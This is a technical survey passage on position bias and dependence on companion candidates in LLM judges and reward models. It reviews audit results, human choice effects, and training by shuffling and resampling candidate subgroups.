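*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains one of the clearest audits of trained models. The paper introduces Rubric-ARM, a pairwise reward model that writes a list of criteria for the prompt and then compares two answers against it. The team tested Rubric-ARM and four other trained pairwise models on six benchmarks, with the answers in the dataset's order, with every pair flipped, and with the order of each pair chosen at random. The table gives accuracy in per cent on two of the benchmarks, both of which test instruction following. The last column gives the gap between the highest and lowest of the three results, averaged over all six benchmarks.

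| Model | PPE-IFEval, two fixed orders | PPE-IFEval, random order | InfoBench, two fixed orders | InfoBench, random order | Average gap, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 29.6 / 75.8 | 51.0 | 62.3 / 74.2 | 68.2 | 22.1 |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen base) | 54.8 / 50.4 | 55.2 | 81.8 / 69.9 | 71.3 | 4.6 |
| RM-R1-7B (DeepSeek base) | 52.8 / 54.7 | 51.0 | 78.3 / 68.4 | 70.3 | 6.2 |
| Rubric-RM | 70.8 / 67.2 | 67.0 | 80.9 / 78.5 | 80.8 | 2.5 |
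| Rubric-ARM | 71.8 / 71.0 | 70.8 | 86.1 / 87.9 | 86.1 | 1.3 |

RRM-7B's 29.6% is well below the 50% or so that guessing would give. A model can score this low if it favours one position and the better answers are mostly in the other. For example, a model that always picks the first answer scores 100% when every better answer comes first and 0% when the order is flipped. Flipping at random brings its score to about 50%, which is why RRM-7B's 51.0% in random order does not reveal the problem.

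The two accuracies also limit how many verdicts can have flipped. If RRM-7B is right in both orders on $a$% of the pairs, it is right in only one order on $(75.8-a)+(29.6-a)=105.4-2a$ per cent, and these are the pairs that flip. Since $a$ can't exceed 29.6, at least 46.2% flip. The flipped pairs and those right in both orders can't add up to more than 100%, so $a$ is at least 5.4 and at most 94.6% flip.

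By the same calculation, Rubric-ARM's accuracies of 71.8% and 71.0% on PPE-IFEval are consistent with any flip rate from 0.8% to 57.2%, because flips from wrong to right can offset flips from right to wrong. Still, RRM-7B's result suggests that the better answers in this dataset are mostly in one position, so a strong preference for either position would probably have produced a larger gap in Rubric-ARM's accuracy. The small gap is therefore fair evidence against a systematic position preference, but not against flips in both directions.

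Gaps of a few points may also be due to chance. Accuracy in random order should be close to the average of the two fixed orders, but it often isn't. On FollowBench, another of the six benchmarks, RM-R1-7B with the DeepSeek base scored 79.0% and 70.6% in the fixed orders but 69.7% in random order, about five points below their average. The paper reports a 9.3-point gap for this case, which is the difference between the best fixed order and random order. The two fixed orders differ by 8.4 points. Chance variation of that size cannot explain RRM-7B's 46.2-point gap, or its 44.0-point gap on IFBench, but it makes the ranking of the other models less certain.

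*AesRM* (Han, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained two pairwise reward models on experts' judgements of how generated videos look. AesRM-Base gives only a verdict, while AesRM-CoT writes out its reasoning first. The paper measured position bias directly, as the share of pairs on which the preference flips when the two videos are swapped, and compared both models with UniRM, a general-purpose pairwise reward model.

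| Model | Flip rate on AesVideo-Bench | Flip rate on GenAI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| UniRM | 29.9% | 10.4% |
| AesRM-Base | 16.4% | 10.5% |
| AesRM-CoT | 21.1% | 10.8% |

AesVideo-Bench comes from the same annotation project as the AesRM training data, which gives the two new models an advantage there. On GenAI-Bench, which records general human preferences, all three flip about equally often. The audit therefore supports lower order sensitivity on familiar material but no general improvement. (The paper's text puts both AesRM models below 20% throughout, but its own table has AesRM-CoT at 21.1%.)

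The ranking of the two AesRM models depends on the measure. On AesVideo-Bench, AesRM-CoT is slightly more accurate than AesRM-Base, at 69.4% against 68.9%, but it changes its preference more often when the order changes. If those accuracies are averages over both orders, AesRM-Base is right in both orders on about 60.6% of pairs, against about 58.9% for AesRM-CoT.

Lukassen and colleagues audited typed decision models, a related kind of model that returns a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. Most are fine-tuned language models. On 439 pairs, all eight models showed a position bias despite instructions to ignore order. The bias was 8 points for Jev and 24 for Tev1, the most sensitive model. Verdicts alone understated the effect, because on roughly a fifth of the prompts, swapping the order moved the typical model's probability by more than 0.10 without changing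 the verdict. Developers who use such a probability as a reward would pass that shift on to the policy.

### Prompted judges

Most of the evidence on order comes from prompted judges. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) used the swap test and found strong position bias in every judge it examined, mostly towards the first answer. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) applied the test to 1,120 pairs. Llama3-8B-Instruct gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of them, Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 44.4% and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite on 25.3%.

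How much of this is just random error? Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, offer a simple check. Suppose a judge has a stable preference between two answers and picks the preferred one with probability $p$ each time, whatever the order. Its verdict then changes between the two presentations with probability

$$2p(1-p)\le 0.5.$$

Noise of this kind can never push the flip rate above 50%. A judge that ignores content and picks the first answer with probability $q$ behaves differently. It names different winners whenever it picks the same position twice, which has probability

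$$q^2+(1-q)^2\ge 0.5.$$

Awuni and colleagues collected 9,312 judgements from four families of open-weight models. Each family judged six pairings of answers to 194 prompts in both orders. Overall, the judges chose the first answer 77.8% of the time. Swapping the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, with rates of 78.8% for Gemma, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen. If Gemma's verdicts depended on position alone, its 78.8% rate would correspond to choosing the first answer about 88% of the time. The rates for Llama and Qwen are below 50%, so they could reflect noise, a mild position bias, or both.

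In that study, Awuni and colleagues mainly tested whether judges favour answers from their own model family, but order sensitivity complicated the measurement. When a verdict reversed with the order, they counted the pair as a tie. With this scoring, candidates received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge of their own family than from other judges. Among pairs with stable verdicts, the gap was 21.1 points. Selecting stable pairs also changes the mix of judges, with Qwen contributing many more pairs than Gemma, so the larger number isn't a corrected estimate. But treating reversals as ties clearly removes some real preferences along with the position bias.

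These models date from 2024, and newer judges can do much better. In the audit by Lukassen and colleagues, the position excess was at most 6 points for five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with 37 and 21 points for two from 2024. Every typed decision model did worse than the best 2026 judge on the same pairs, and Jev, one of the least sensitive of them, did worse than all five. The cause is unclear because the two kinds of model differ in training, in the form of the request and in whether they write an explanation. We therefore can't assume from recent progress in prompted judges that a newly trained reward model is equally stable.

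### Which pairs flip

Shi and colleagues used over 150,000 evaluations by 15 prompted judges to study what predicts flips. They first sent some prompts three times in the same order, and the capable judges answered consistently enough to rule out chance as the cause of the flips. They then ran a stepwise regression, which adds and drops predictors according to how much they improve the fit. The quality gap between the answers had a strong effect, and length had a weak one. The judge's model family and the task also mattered, and the same judge could favour the first position on one task and the second on another.

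Shi and colleagues calculate the quality gap from the judges' own verdicts, so some of the link between small gaps and frequent flips is built into the measure. They define the gap as the distance of a candidate's win rate from an even split, and they count every flipped pair as a tie. With a flip rate $f$ and no other ties, a win rate can't exceed $1-f/2$, so the gap can't exceed $(1-f)/2$. For a judge that flips on 60% of pairs, the gap is at most 0.2.

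Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, avoid this problem by taking the quality gap from human ratings. They asked six small language models to compare 200 school texts for ease of understanding and 200 student essays for quality, with each pair shown in both orders. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of the pairs in the quarter with the closest human ratings and 96% in the quarter with the widest gap. The figures for Gemma-3-12B were 57% and 96%. The pattern held for every model on both sets of texts, so the quality gap predicts flips even when the judge has no part in measuring it.

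A model's confidence also predicts whether its verdict will flip. In the audit of typed decision models, 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. These figures pool changes in position with most of the other irrelevant changes the audit tested. The pattern fits the earlier calculation, in which a fixed bonus for one position changes the winner only when the content doesn't strongly favor one candidate.

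### Groups of three or more

Larger groups have too many orders to test them all. Shi and colleagues use only as many orders as there are candidates, chosen so that each candidate appears in every position exactly once. They ask the judge only to pick the best candidate. For toasts A, B and C, the orders could be ABC, BCA and CAB. This balances positions but not neighbours, because A comes immediately before B in two of the three orders and B never comes immediately before A.

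Consistency also becomes harder as groups grow. A judge that picks at random names the same winner in both orders of a pair half the time, but across three orders of a triple only one time in nine, so consistency rates for pairs and triples aren't directly comparable. Order can still have a large effect in larger groups. For one trained preference model, whether the top choice was correct depended on order for 65.4% of queries.

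Position bias also depends on how the judge produces its list. In the list-wise tests of *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, it was highest when the judge was asked for the list directly and lowest with a method that used an intermediate step.

### Consistent errors and cheap flips

Consistency when the order changes is only weak evidence of a model's quality. A model that always prefers the longer toast is perfectly consistent, even if the longer toast is often worse. The student essays provide a less extreme example. Brocai and Becker found that Ministral-3-14B kept its verdict on 83% of pairs and the smaller Ministral-3-3B on 78%, but the smaller model had the higher rank correlation with the human ratings, 0.73 compared with 0.69.

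Conversely, a model can flip often and still rank well. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on 22% of the pairs of school texts and GPT-5.4-nano on 78%, but their correlations with the human ranking were 0.68 and 0.69. Brocai and Becker explain this with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts differ by exactly $|\Delta|$ when the candidates' scores differ by $\Delta$. Under this model, a flip between toasts 0.1 points apart is unsurprising and matters little, but one between toasts 3 points apart is a serious error.

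Across the 12 combinations of model and text collection, consistency on the quarter of pairs that were farthest apart correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.90. For consistency on all pairs, the correlation was 0.56 and not statistically significant. Twelve points are too few to rule out a moderate relationship for all pairs, but the results support reporting flips separately for close and distant pairs.

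The argument that errors on near-ties do little harm depends on how developers use the verdicts. Brocai and Becker built each ranking from many comparisons in both orders, so errors on close pairs could cancel out. A reward model in reinforcement learning may score a group only once. If four equally good toasts get slightly different scores because of their order, GRPO's rescaling turns those differences into advantages of ordinary size.

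## Audits that change the companions

To test composition invariance, an auditor keeps two candidates fixed, replaces a third or adds one, and checks whether the two keep their relative order. If the model returns scores or probabilities, the auditor can also measure how much the odds between the two change, which detects shifts too small to reverse their order.

Adding a candidate can change the positions of the others, which complicates this test. If toast C joins the front of a list with A and B, A and B each move down one place. Putting C at the end leaves them where they were, but the list is still longer, and *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that language models put more of their probability on early options as a list grows. An auditor can replace the third candidate instead of adding one, so that A and B keep their places, or average over orders in which A comes before B as often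 as after it. Repeating the same input, as in an order audit, shows how much of any change is random.

### Replacing the third answer

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, ran the replacement test on answers from UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with several model answers each. Two prompted Llama 3 models each judged the groups {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}, and the researchers counted a reversal when a model ranked A above B in one group and below B in the other. They always presented A directly before B, with C or D either before or after the pair.

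| Judge | Reversals, replaced answer last | Reversals, replaced answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

The difference between the columns is consistent with causal attention. An answer at the end of the list can change the model's final output but not how it processes A and B, while an answer at the front can change both. Replacing C with D at the front also shifts the positions of A and B if C and D differ in length, so the higher rates may include a small position effect.

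Tripathi and colleagues don't report how often a judge reverses itself when shown the same group twice, so the absolute reversal rates are hard to interpret. A judge that ranks A above B in 94% of runs would reverse itself on about 11% of repeated groups, even with the same companions. Such randomness doesn't readily explain why the rate rises by more than six points when the replaced answer moves to the front.

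The same judges also gave inconsistent verdicts on pairs. In 10.8% of samples for the smaller model and 7.6% for the larger, the judge preferred A to B and B to C but did not prefer A to C. Any ranking of the whole group must then disagree with at least one of these verdicts.

### Adding an option to a decision model

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, controlled for both position and randomness. They tested Jev, one of the typed decision models in the order audit by Lukassen and colleagues, and fixed their hypotheses, test items and analysis code before measuring anything. Given a short text, such as a bank customer's message, and a list of labels, Jev assigns a probability to each label. For each text, they took the correct label and the strongest wrong one, added a third label, and measured the change in the log-odds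 between the original two. They used 647 texts, about a quarter of the total, for which both original labels had a probability of at least 5% in a preliminary run.

Jev received the two original labels in both orders and the three labels in all six possible orders. Each comparison averaged over matched orders, with the correct label before the wrong one half the time.

Jev returns slightly different probabilities when it receives the same request twice, so the log-odds would change a little even if the added label had no effect. Let $\Delta$ be the measured change, $d$ the true change, and $v_2$ and $v_3$ the variances of the noise with two and three labels. If the noise is independent across calls, then

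$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]=d^2+v_2+v_3.$$

Running each list a second time gives an estimate of the noise. The difference $n$ between two runs of the same list contains no true change, so $\mathbb{E}[n^2]=2v$. Subtracting half the squared differences therefore leaves the squared true change:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Delta^2-\tfrac12\big(n_2^2+n_3^2\big)\Big]=d^2.$$

The typical shift in the table is the square root of the average of this quantity over texts. A shift of 0.3 would change a probability of 70% to about 76% or 63%, depending on its direction. The average shift pools the bank messages with a second collection of requests, and a positive value favours the correct label. The other columns cover only the bank messages.

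| Added label | Typical shift | Average shift, label last | Average shift, label first | Probability the label took | Top choice changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated topic | 0.20 | +0.05 | −0.01 | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Random, same topic | 0.20 | +0.03 | +0.05 | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| Similar to the correct label | 0.31 | +0.01 | +0.10 | 1.0% | 5.3% |
| Similar to the wrong label | 0.32 | +0.10 | +0.18 | 1.3% | 5.4% |
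| Paraphrase of the wrong label | 0.52 | +0.36 | +0.57 | 10.4% | 14.7% |

Every added label changed the odds, even when the label itself received almost no probability. Rescaling can't cause this, because dividing independent scores by a new total leaves their ratios unchanged. A comparison model that scores each label separately had typical shifts of only 0.01 to 0.03, so the test gives a result near zero where it should. The top choice was far more stable than the odds, although it changed on only 1.0% of texts when Jev reread the same two labels.

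Two theories of choice make different predictions about adding a paraphrase. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the paraphrase competes with every label, so it takes probability from the correct label too. Under elimination by aspects, a theory in which people discard options that lack some desired feature, the paraphrase takes probability only from the label it paraphrases. Jev's average behaviour fell between the two predictions.

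| | Correct label | Wrong label | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding the paraphrase | 65.6% | 34.4% | |
| IIA prediction | 49% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Elimination by aspects prediction | 65.6% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Measured | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |

The odds of the correct label over the wrong one therefore rose from 1.9 to 2.7. That helped here, but if a groupwise reward model behaved this way, an answer could outrank a slightly better one because the policy had sampled the better answer twice in different words.

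The shifts also grew with the length of the list. When Rajput and colleagues padded the list with unrelated labels, the typical shift was 0.26 with 4 labels, 0.53 with 16 and 1.02 with 255. Asking a separate yes/no question about each label cut the shift to below 0.02 but lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points.

Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, repeated the test on Laya, an open model that reads the text and all the options in one pass. For each question, they shuffled the wrong options, added them to the list one at a time, and put the correct option in a random position. They then tracked the correct option's lead over one fixed wrong option.

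IIA failed again, as adding options increased the correct option's lead over its rival in both models. Each doubling of the list raised the lead in raw score by 0.24 to 0.54 points in the released model and by 0.80 to 2.07 in a version that Khan and colleagues had fine-tuned. The fine-tuned model's scores are on a larger scale, and Laya divides them by five before computing probabilities, so its log-odds rose by about 0.16 to 0.41 per doubling. Khan and colleagues did not control how similar the added options were to the rival, so the cause may differ from Jev's.

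They also checked how often the extra options changed the winner. If extra options never affected the relative ranking of two options, the correct one would win the full list exactly when it beat each rival in a two-option question. These two outcomes matched on 78% to 94% of the longest lists. In 22% to 38% of the longest lists that Laya got wrong, the correct option had still won every two-option question. Position may account for some of these reversals, since reordering the options alone changed 2% to 12% of Laya's answers to 12-option questions.

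Jev and Laya choose among short labels, usually with one correct answer, whereas a reward model scores long answers, several of which may be good. The size of the shifts is therefore a poor guide to what a reward model would do. Laya's architecture is more comparable, because it lets the options exchange information and then converts the internal state at each option's marker into a score, much as the groupwise model of Yang and colleagues scores responses. The results show that a joint scorer can violate IIA even when auditors control for order, and the same test would work on a groupwise reward model.

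### Near-copies among real answers

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test on full answers in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. Eight language models answered 200 prompts, and four prompted judges picked the best of two or three answers. Answers from related models, such as two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, served as near-copies.

Bakshi and colleagues took answers A and A′ from two related models and answer B from a model unrelated to them. They compared the odds of B over A in the group {A, A′, B} with the odds in {A, U, B}, where U came from an unrelated model about as strong as the one behind A′. They rotated each group through three orders, but rotation alone doesn't remove the effect of position bias on the odds. A judge that sometimes picks a position regardless of content still pulls every answer's share towards one third, and how much this changes the odds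 depends on the strength of the third answer (A′ or U). Matching U to A′ in strength removes most of the resulting difference between the groups.

Pooled over all prompts, adding the near-copy A′ raised the odds of B over A by about a tenth (0.10 in log-odds, 95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). This doesn't prove that the judges violated IIA on any single prompt. Related models tend to do well on the same prompts, so A′ takes many of its votes on prompts where A would otherwise have won easily. This lowers A's total more than B's even if the odds of B over A stay fixed on every prompt.

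When Bakshi and colleagues compared the odds within each prompt, the average shift was 0.03, with an interval of −0.03 to 0.09. Two judges still showed a clear shift of 0.12 each, and the other two did not. Reward models compare candidates for the same prompt, so the within-prompt result is the relevant one for them. It suggests that the effect is smaller than the pooled figure and varies widely between judges. Samples from one policy may be closer to each other than these answers were, so the effect could be larger for them.

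Companions can also change an answer's score without changing its rank. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) compared judges' ratings of the same answer with and without other answers present. On TruthfulQA benchmark questions, Mistral-7B rated an answer higher when the other answers were all correct and lower when they were all wrong, while some other judges did the opposite. This violates the strong form of composition invariance. If the shift is equal for every candidate in a group, GRPO removes it by subtracting the group average, but it would still mislead a developer who compares scores across groups.

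### How companions affect people

Some dependence on companions may already be present in the labels. Experiments on human choice have found three effects that can change the odds between two options:

- In the similarity effect, a new option takes choices mainly from options like it. A second conventional toast would hurt B more than the joke toast A.
- In the attraction effect, as *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) defines it, people are shown a decoy that is clearly worse than one of the original options but not the other, and the better option of that kind gains. An annotator torn between A and B might lean towards A after reading another toast with a weaker joke.
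- In the compromise effect, a new option makes an existing one look like a middle course. A ten-minute speech could make the long toast C seem reasonable beside the two-sentence D.

Rajput and colleagues trace these effects to Tversky's *Elimination by Aspects* (1972), *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* by Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), and Simonson's *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989). Similarity and attraction can have opposite effects, since a new toast similar to A may take choices from A or make A look better by comparison. Jev's results went in the direction of similarity, but Rajput and colleagues did not fully test for attraction because they did not build decoys that were clearly worse than one option.

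If such effects influence annotators who read several answers together, the resulting ranking will include them, and subgroup resampling can't remove them. Their strength in rankings of model answers is less certain. Bakshi and colleagues examined PRISM data, in which 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen. They found a clear similarity effect in choices for only one pair of related models, Claude 2.0 and 2.1, with a log-odds shift of 0.40 (interval 0.08 to 0.69).

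### Companions in the training pairs

Companions can affect a pointwise reward model only through its training data. Evidence that they do comes from VideoReward, a model trained on human preferences between generated videos. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compared four video generators by their win rates, both in human judgments and in VideoReward's scores.

| Generator | In VideoReward's training data | Wins according to people | Wins according to VideoReward | Difference in points |
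|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling | yes, in other versions | 64.6% | 70.9% | +6.3 |
| CogVideo | yes | 28.1% | 40.9% | +12.8 |
| Sora | no | 61.9% | 47.9% | −14.0 |
| HunyuanVideo | no | 47.6% | 41.1% | −6.5 |

VideoReward overrated the two generators it had seen in training and underrated the two it had not. Li and colleagues calculate that, with only four generators, chance would produce this pattern one time in eight, so the table is weak evidence by itself. VideoReward also ranked the generators in the same order as people did, though HunyuanVideo and CogVideo were almost tied.

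Li and colleagues provide stronger evidence that training pairs encourage this kind of error. On three benchmarks of human preferences, they predicted 74% to 78% of the labels from the identities of the two generators, without using the videos. That was more accurate than VideoReward on all three. A reward model trained on similar pairs can therefore reduce its loss by recognising which generator made a video, just as a joint scorer can exploit position when better answers usually come first. Recognising the generator doesn't help predict the label when both videos come from the same one.

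Li and colleagues built such pairs by changing one property of a generated video, for example by shuffling its segments or re-rendering it from an altered prompt. The original is the better video by construction, so the pair needs no human label. Five of their eight types of change keep the same generator, and the other three use a weaker one. They trained a new model with VideoReward's architecture and base model on 160,000 of these pairs, and also continued training VideoReward itself on them. The table shows percentage accuracy on human preferences, excluding ties.

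| Training data | VBench-2.0 | VideoGen-RewardBench | GenAI-Bench | MJ-Bench-Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences (VideoReward) | 56.3 | 73.2 | 69.9 | 66.4 |
| Constructed pairs | 60.1 | 71.5 | 67.9 | 61.2 |
| Constructed pairs, same generator only | not reported | 69.6 | 66.3 | 60.7 |
| Human preferences, then constructed pairs | 63.5 | 73.3 | 68.2 | 69.0 |

Removing the pairs with a substituted generator cost at most 1.9 points, so pairs from the same generator account for most of what the model learned from constructed data. The largest gain over VideoReward was on VBench-2.0, which includes the two generators that VideoReward had not seen. (MJ-Bench-Video has only 116 comparisons, so its differences amount to a few videos.)

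These results don't isolate the effect of pairing videos from the same generator, because the constructed pairs also differ from the human data in number, content and source of labels. The added training also didn't bring the generators' win rates closer to the human ones. Under the further-trained VideoReward, CogVideo won 9.7% of its comparisons and Kling won 81.2%, which exaggerates the difference between them. Exaggerating a difference in the right direction doesn't lower accuracy on pairs, so the model could improve on the benchmark while its estimates of win rates got worse.

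A reward model that scores well on a benchmark by recognising which model wrote each candidate would have much less information to rank by in GRPO, where all the candidates in a group come from one policy.

In 1.8 million human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing language models, Bakshi and colleagues found that the log-odds between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as large as Bradley–Terry scores implied. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, although their results against other models implied 60.3%. A reward model trained on a mixture of pairs might also underestimate the gaps between samples from one policy. In human preferences over summaries, Bakshi and colleagues estimated a multiplier of 1.17 for pairs from the same policy, but they did not find the effect in the training portion alone.

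## Training on shuffled candidates and resampled subgroups

The easiest way to make a reward model's scores depend less on candidate order and on which other candidates are in the group is to change its training examples. Developers can shuffle the candidates, resample subgroups of them, or do both, without new labels or a new architecture.

### From one ranking to many examples

Suppose annotators have ranked $K$ candidates for a prompt. Each time the group comes up in training, the training program does the following:

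1. Choose a size $k$ between 2 and $K$, and draw $k$ candidates at random without looking at their ranks. Call this subgroup $S$.
2. Put the drawn candidates in a random order $\pi$.
3. Give each candidate its rank within the subgroup, which is one more than the number of drawn candidates that the annotators placed above it.
4. Run the model on the subgroup in that order and compute the loss against those ranks.

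With the Bradley–Terry loss averaged over pairs, the last step computes

$$\mathcal{L}(S,\pi)=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{a\succ b}-\log\sigma\big(s(a\mid S,\pi)-s(b\mid S,\pi)\big),$$

where the sum covers every pair in $S$ and $a\succ b$ means that the annotators ranked $a$ above $b$. Fixing $k=K$ gives shuffling alone, and skipping step 2 gives resampling alone.

From the toast ranking A, B, C, D, the program might draw A, C and D and present them as D, A, C. Their labels are third, first and second. If the model scores them 0, 2 and 1, A leads C by one point and D by two, and C leads D by one. The losses for these three pairs are 0.31, 0.13 and 0.31, with a mean of 0.25.

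Four ranked toasts give 11 subgroups of two or more, which can be presented in 60 ways: 12 for pairs, 24 for triples and 24 for the full group. With eight candidates, the full group alone has 40,320 orders, and the smaller subgroups bring the total to 109,592. No developer will train on all of them, so the rule for choosing the subgroup size $k$ matters. Drawing uniformly from the 11 toast subgroups produces pairs 55% of the time and the full group 9%, while drawing uniformly from the 60 presentations produces pairs 20% of the time and the full group 40%. A sensible rule favours the sizes expected in use.

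All the presentations come from one annotation, so if an annotator wrongly placed C above D, the mistake appears in 38 of the 60 presentations. Repetition can also cause overfitting, as the InstructGPT team found before they put all the pairs from one ranking into a single training item. Subgroups overlap even more than pairs do. In a group of four, each candidate belongs to three pairs but seven subgroups, and in a group of eight, to seven pairs but 127 subgroups.

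Keeping a ranking's subgroups in the same update helps for a similar reason. The model takes one step based on the whole ranking, rather than many steps towards the same few labels. This doesn't save computation as it did for InstructGPT, because a groupwise model must process each presentation separately. Drawing one new subgroup from each ranking on every pass through the data avoids most of the repetition without extra computation.

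### What each step removes

Shuffling breaks the link between slot and label, although position preferences that come from the architecture can remain.

Resampling removes cues that shuffling leaves in place, including group size. A model trained only on groups of four candidates may learn a spacing of scores that suits four, such as one high, one low and two in the middle, and apply it to groups where it doesn't fit.

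If A, B, C and D always appear together, a model can also memorise that B comes second instead of comparing it with the others. Across the seven subgroups that contain B, it ranks first in three and second in four. C ranks first in one of its seven, second in four and third in two. Training on these subgroups therefore forces the model to take account of which toasts are present. It helps less with A and D, because A always comes first and D always comes last, so only new groups can stop a model from memorising their ranks.

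Resampling also varies the spread of quality. A full group always includes its best and worst candidates, whereas the subgroup of B and C contains only two middling toasts. Samples from a single policy often differ just as little, so training on such subgroups helps prepare the reward model to score them. But resampling can't supply comparisons that the original group lacks. For example, if each candidate came from a different model, no subgroup will contain two answers from the same model.

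### How far shuffling goes in practice

The most detailed ablation of shuffling comes from document search. In *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained DebiasFirst, a language model that reorders passages retrieved by a search engine. It reads 20 passages in one call and scores each by how strongly it predicts that passage's label as the first token of its answer. DebiasFirst is a groupwise scorer, though not a reward model, and its training data have a strong position cue because the search engine tends to put relevant passages first.

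They tried two additions to ordinary random shuffling. The first, position-aware augmentation, shuffles a list once, cuts it into blocks and rotates the blocks. If the shuffle puts the toasts in the order CADB, rotating them one at a time also gives ADBC, DBCA and BCAD, so every toast occupies every slot exactly once. Four independent shuffles would put a given toast in every slot only 9% of the time.

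The second addition changes the loss through inverse-propensity weighting. Qiao and colleagues ran an existing ranker on 30,000 shuffled lists and recorded the share of all passages that moved from each input position to each output rank. Without position bias, each of the 400 combinations would have a share of 1/400. During training, they divide the loss on each pair of passages by the product of the two passages' shares. If the ranker moves passages from last position to first rank only half as often as an unbiased one would, a passage that ought to make that move counts double.

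The table gives NDCG@10 averaged over ten test collections. NDCG@10 ranges from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant passages are nearer the top of the first ten results.

| Training method | Search engine's order | Random order | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shuffling | 50.2 | 40.3 | 9.9 |
| Random shuffling | 51.6 | 49.8 | 1.8 |
| Position-aware augmentation | 51.9 | 51.9 | 0.0 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 52.5 | 51.9 | 0.6 |
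| Both additions | 52.4 | 52.0 | 0.4 |

Random shuffling brought most of the improvement. Each of the two additions gained another 2.1 points on randomly ordered input, but combining them gained almost nothing more. When the researchers moved a relevant passage through all 20 positions in a controlled test, the model trained without shuffling did much worse as the passage moved towards the end. Random shuffling reduced this decline, and position-aware augmentation reduced it further.

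Position-aware augmentation outperformed random shuffling fairly consistently, in 11 of 12 collections when the input order was random. The paper doesn't state how many orders of each list the two versions were trained on, so part of the advantage could come from training on more orders rather than better balanced ones.

The paper describes First, the baseline ranker that DebiasFirst builds on, as having no protection against position bias. But on randomly ordered input, First's results are identical to those of the random-shuffling version on every collection. First was probably trained on shuffled lists too, so DebiasFirst's gains over it would be improvements on random shuffling.

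Removing position bias hurt performance when position was informative. With the relevant passage in one of the first three slots, DebiasFirst did worse than all three rankers it was compared with. On Climate-FEVER, a collection of claims about climate change, the model trained without shuffling had the best result of the five in the search engine's order (27.9) and the worst in random order (22.0). The advantage from using position may be worth keeping in a search engine, but it doesn't help a reward model that scores fresh samples from a policy.

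These effects may differ in size in reward models, which usually read fewer candidates, often with a less extreme contrast between relevant and irrelevant ones. But the results show that a model fully trained on a realistic task with random shuffling can still depend measurably on candidate order.

### Bias that is already in the labels

Shuffling moves each label with its candidate, so if the candidate's position when the annotator read it made the label wrong, the label stays wrong.

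Suppose an annotator unaffected by order would choose toast A over toast B 70% of the time, but being shown first on the annotation screen adds 2 to a toast's log-odds of being chosen. A then wins 95% of the time when shown first and 24% when shown second. If the screen order was random, A wins 59% overall, and a reward model trained on these labels still ranks A above B but underestimates its lead. If the screen always showed B first, B wins 76% of the time and the model learns to rank B above A, even if the developer shuffles the data afterwards.

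The DebiasFirst data may contain such a bias. GPT-4 supplied the training rankings, and Qiao and colleagues found that passages near the top of the input also tended to rank near the top. They attribute this to the search engine, which puts relevant passages first. But GPT-4 may also have favoured passages that came early in its input, which would produce the same pattern. Shuffling during training corrects only for the search engine's ordering.

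Developers have to correct for order bias during annotation. They can randomise the order in which annotators see the candidates, which turns a systematic error into noise, or collect rankings of the same group in several orders and combine them. Recording the order takes almost no effort and lets developers check later whether early candidates won too often.

### When the inherited order is wrong

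Resampling assumes that annotators would have ranked the candidates in a subgroup in the same order as they did within the full group. The Plackett–Luce model implies this, but the reversals that Tripathi and colleagues counted suggest that real judges can depart from it.

Suppose the long-winded toast C makes B look brief, so that annotators prefer B to A half the time when C is present but only 35% of the time when it is absent. Every subgroup containing A and B, including the pair alone, keeps the 50% figure from the original group. The model learns to treat A and B alike in all groups, which brings it closer to composition invariance than the annotators are. But its preference still depends on C having been in the original group, and an audit that swaps companions would not detect this.

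In other cases the inherited order is better than a fresh one. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a groupwise reward model for machine translation. They give the example of a restaurant notice in Chinese that means customers pay 75% of the price. One translation says "75% off" and the other "25% off". DeepSeek-R1 gave both a 10 when it scored them separately. When it scored them together, it identified the conflict and gave the incorrect "75% off" a 1 and the correct "25% off" a 10.

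The pattern also appears across a set of difficult translations with idioms and slang. Gemini-2.5-Pro preferred the human translation to a machine translation 51% of the time when it scored the two separately and 89% when it read them together. Seeing another translation can therefore reveal an error that a judge would otherwise miss. Suppose a third translation of the notice mentions a discount without giving a figure. A judge who has seen the correct "25% off" will rank the vague version above "75% off", but a judge who hasn't may prefer "75% off". Ranking all three together and then deleting the correct translation keeps the better-informed ranking of the other two.

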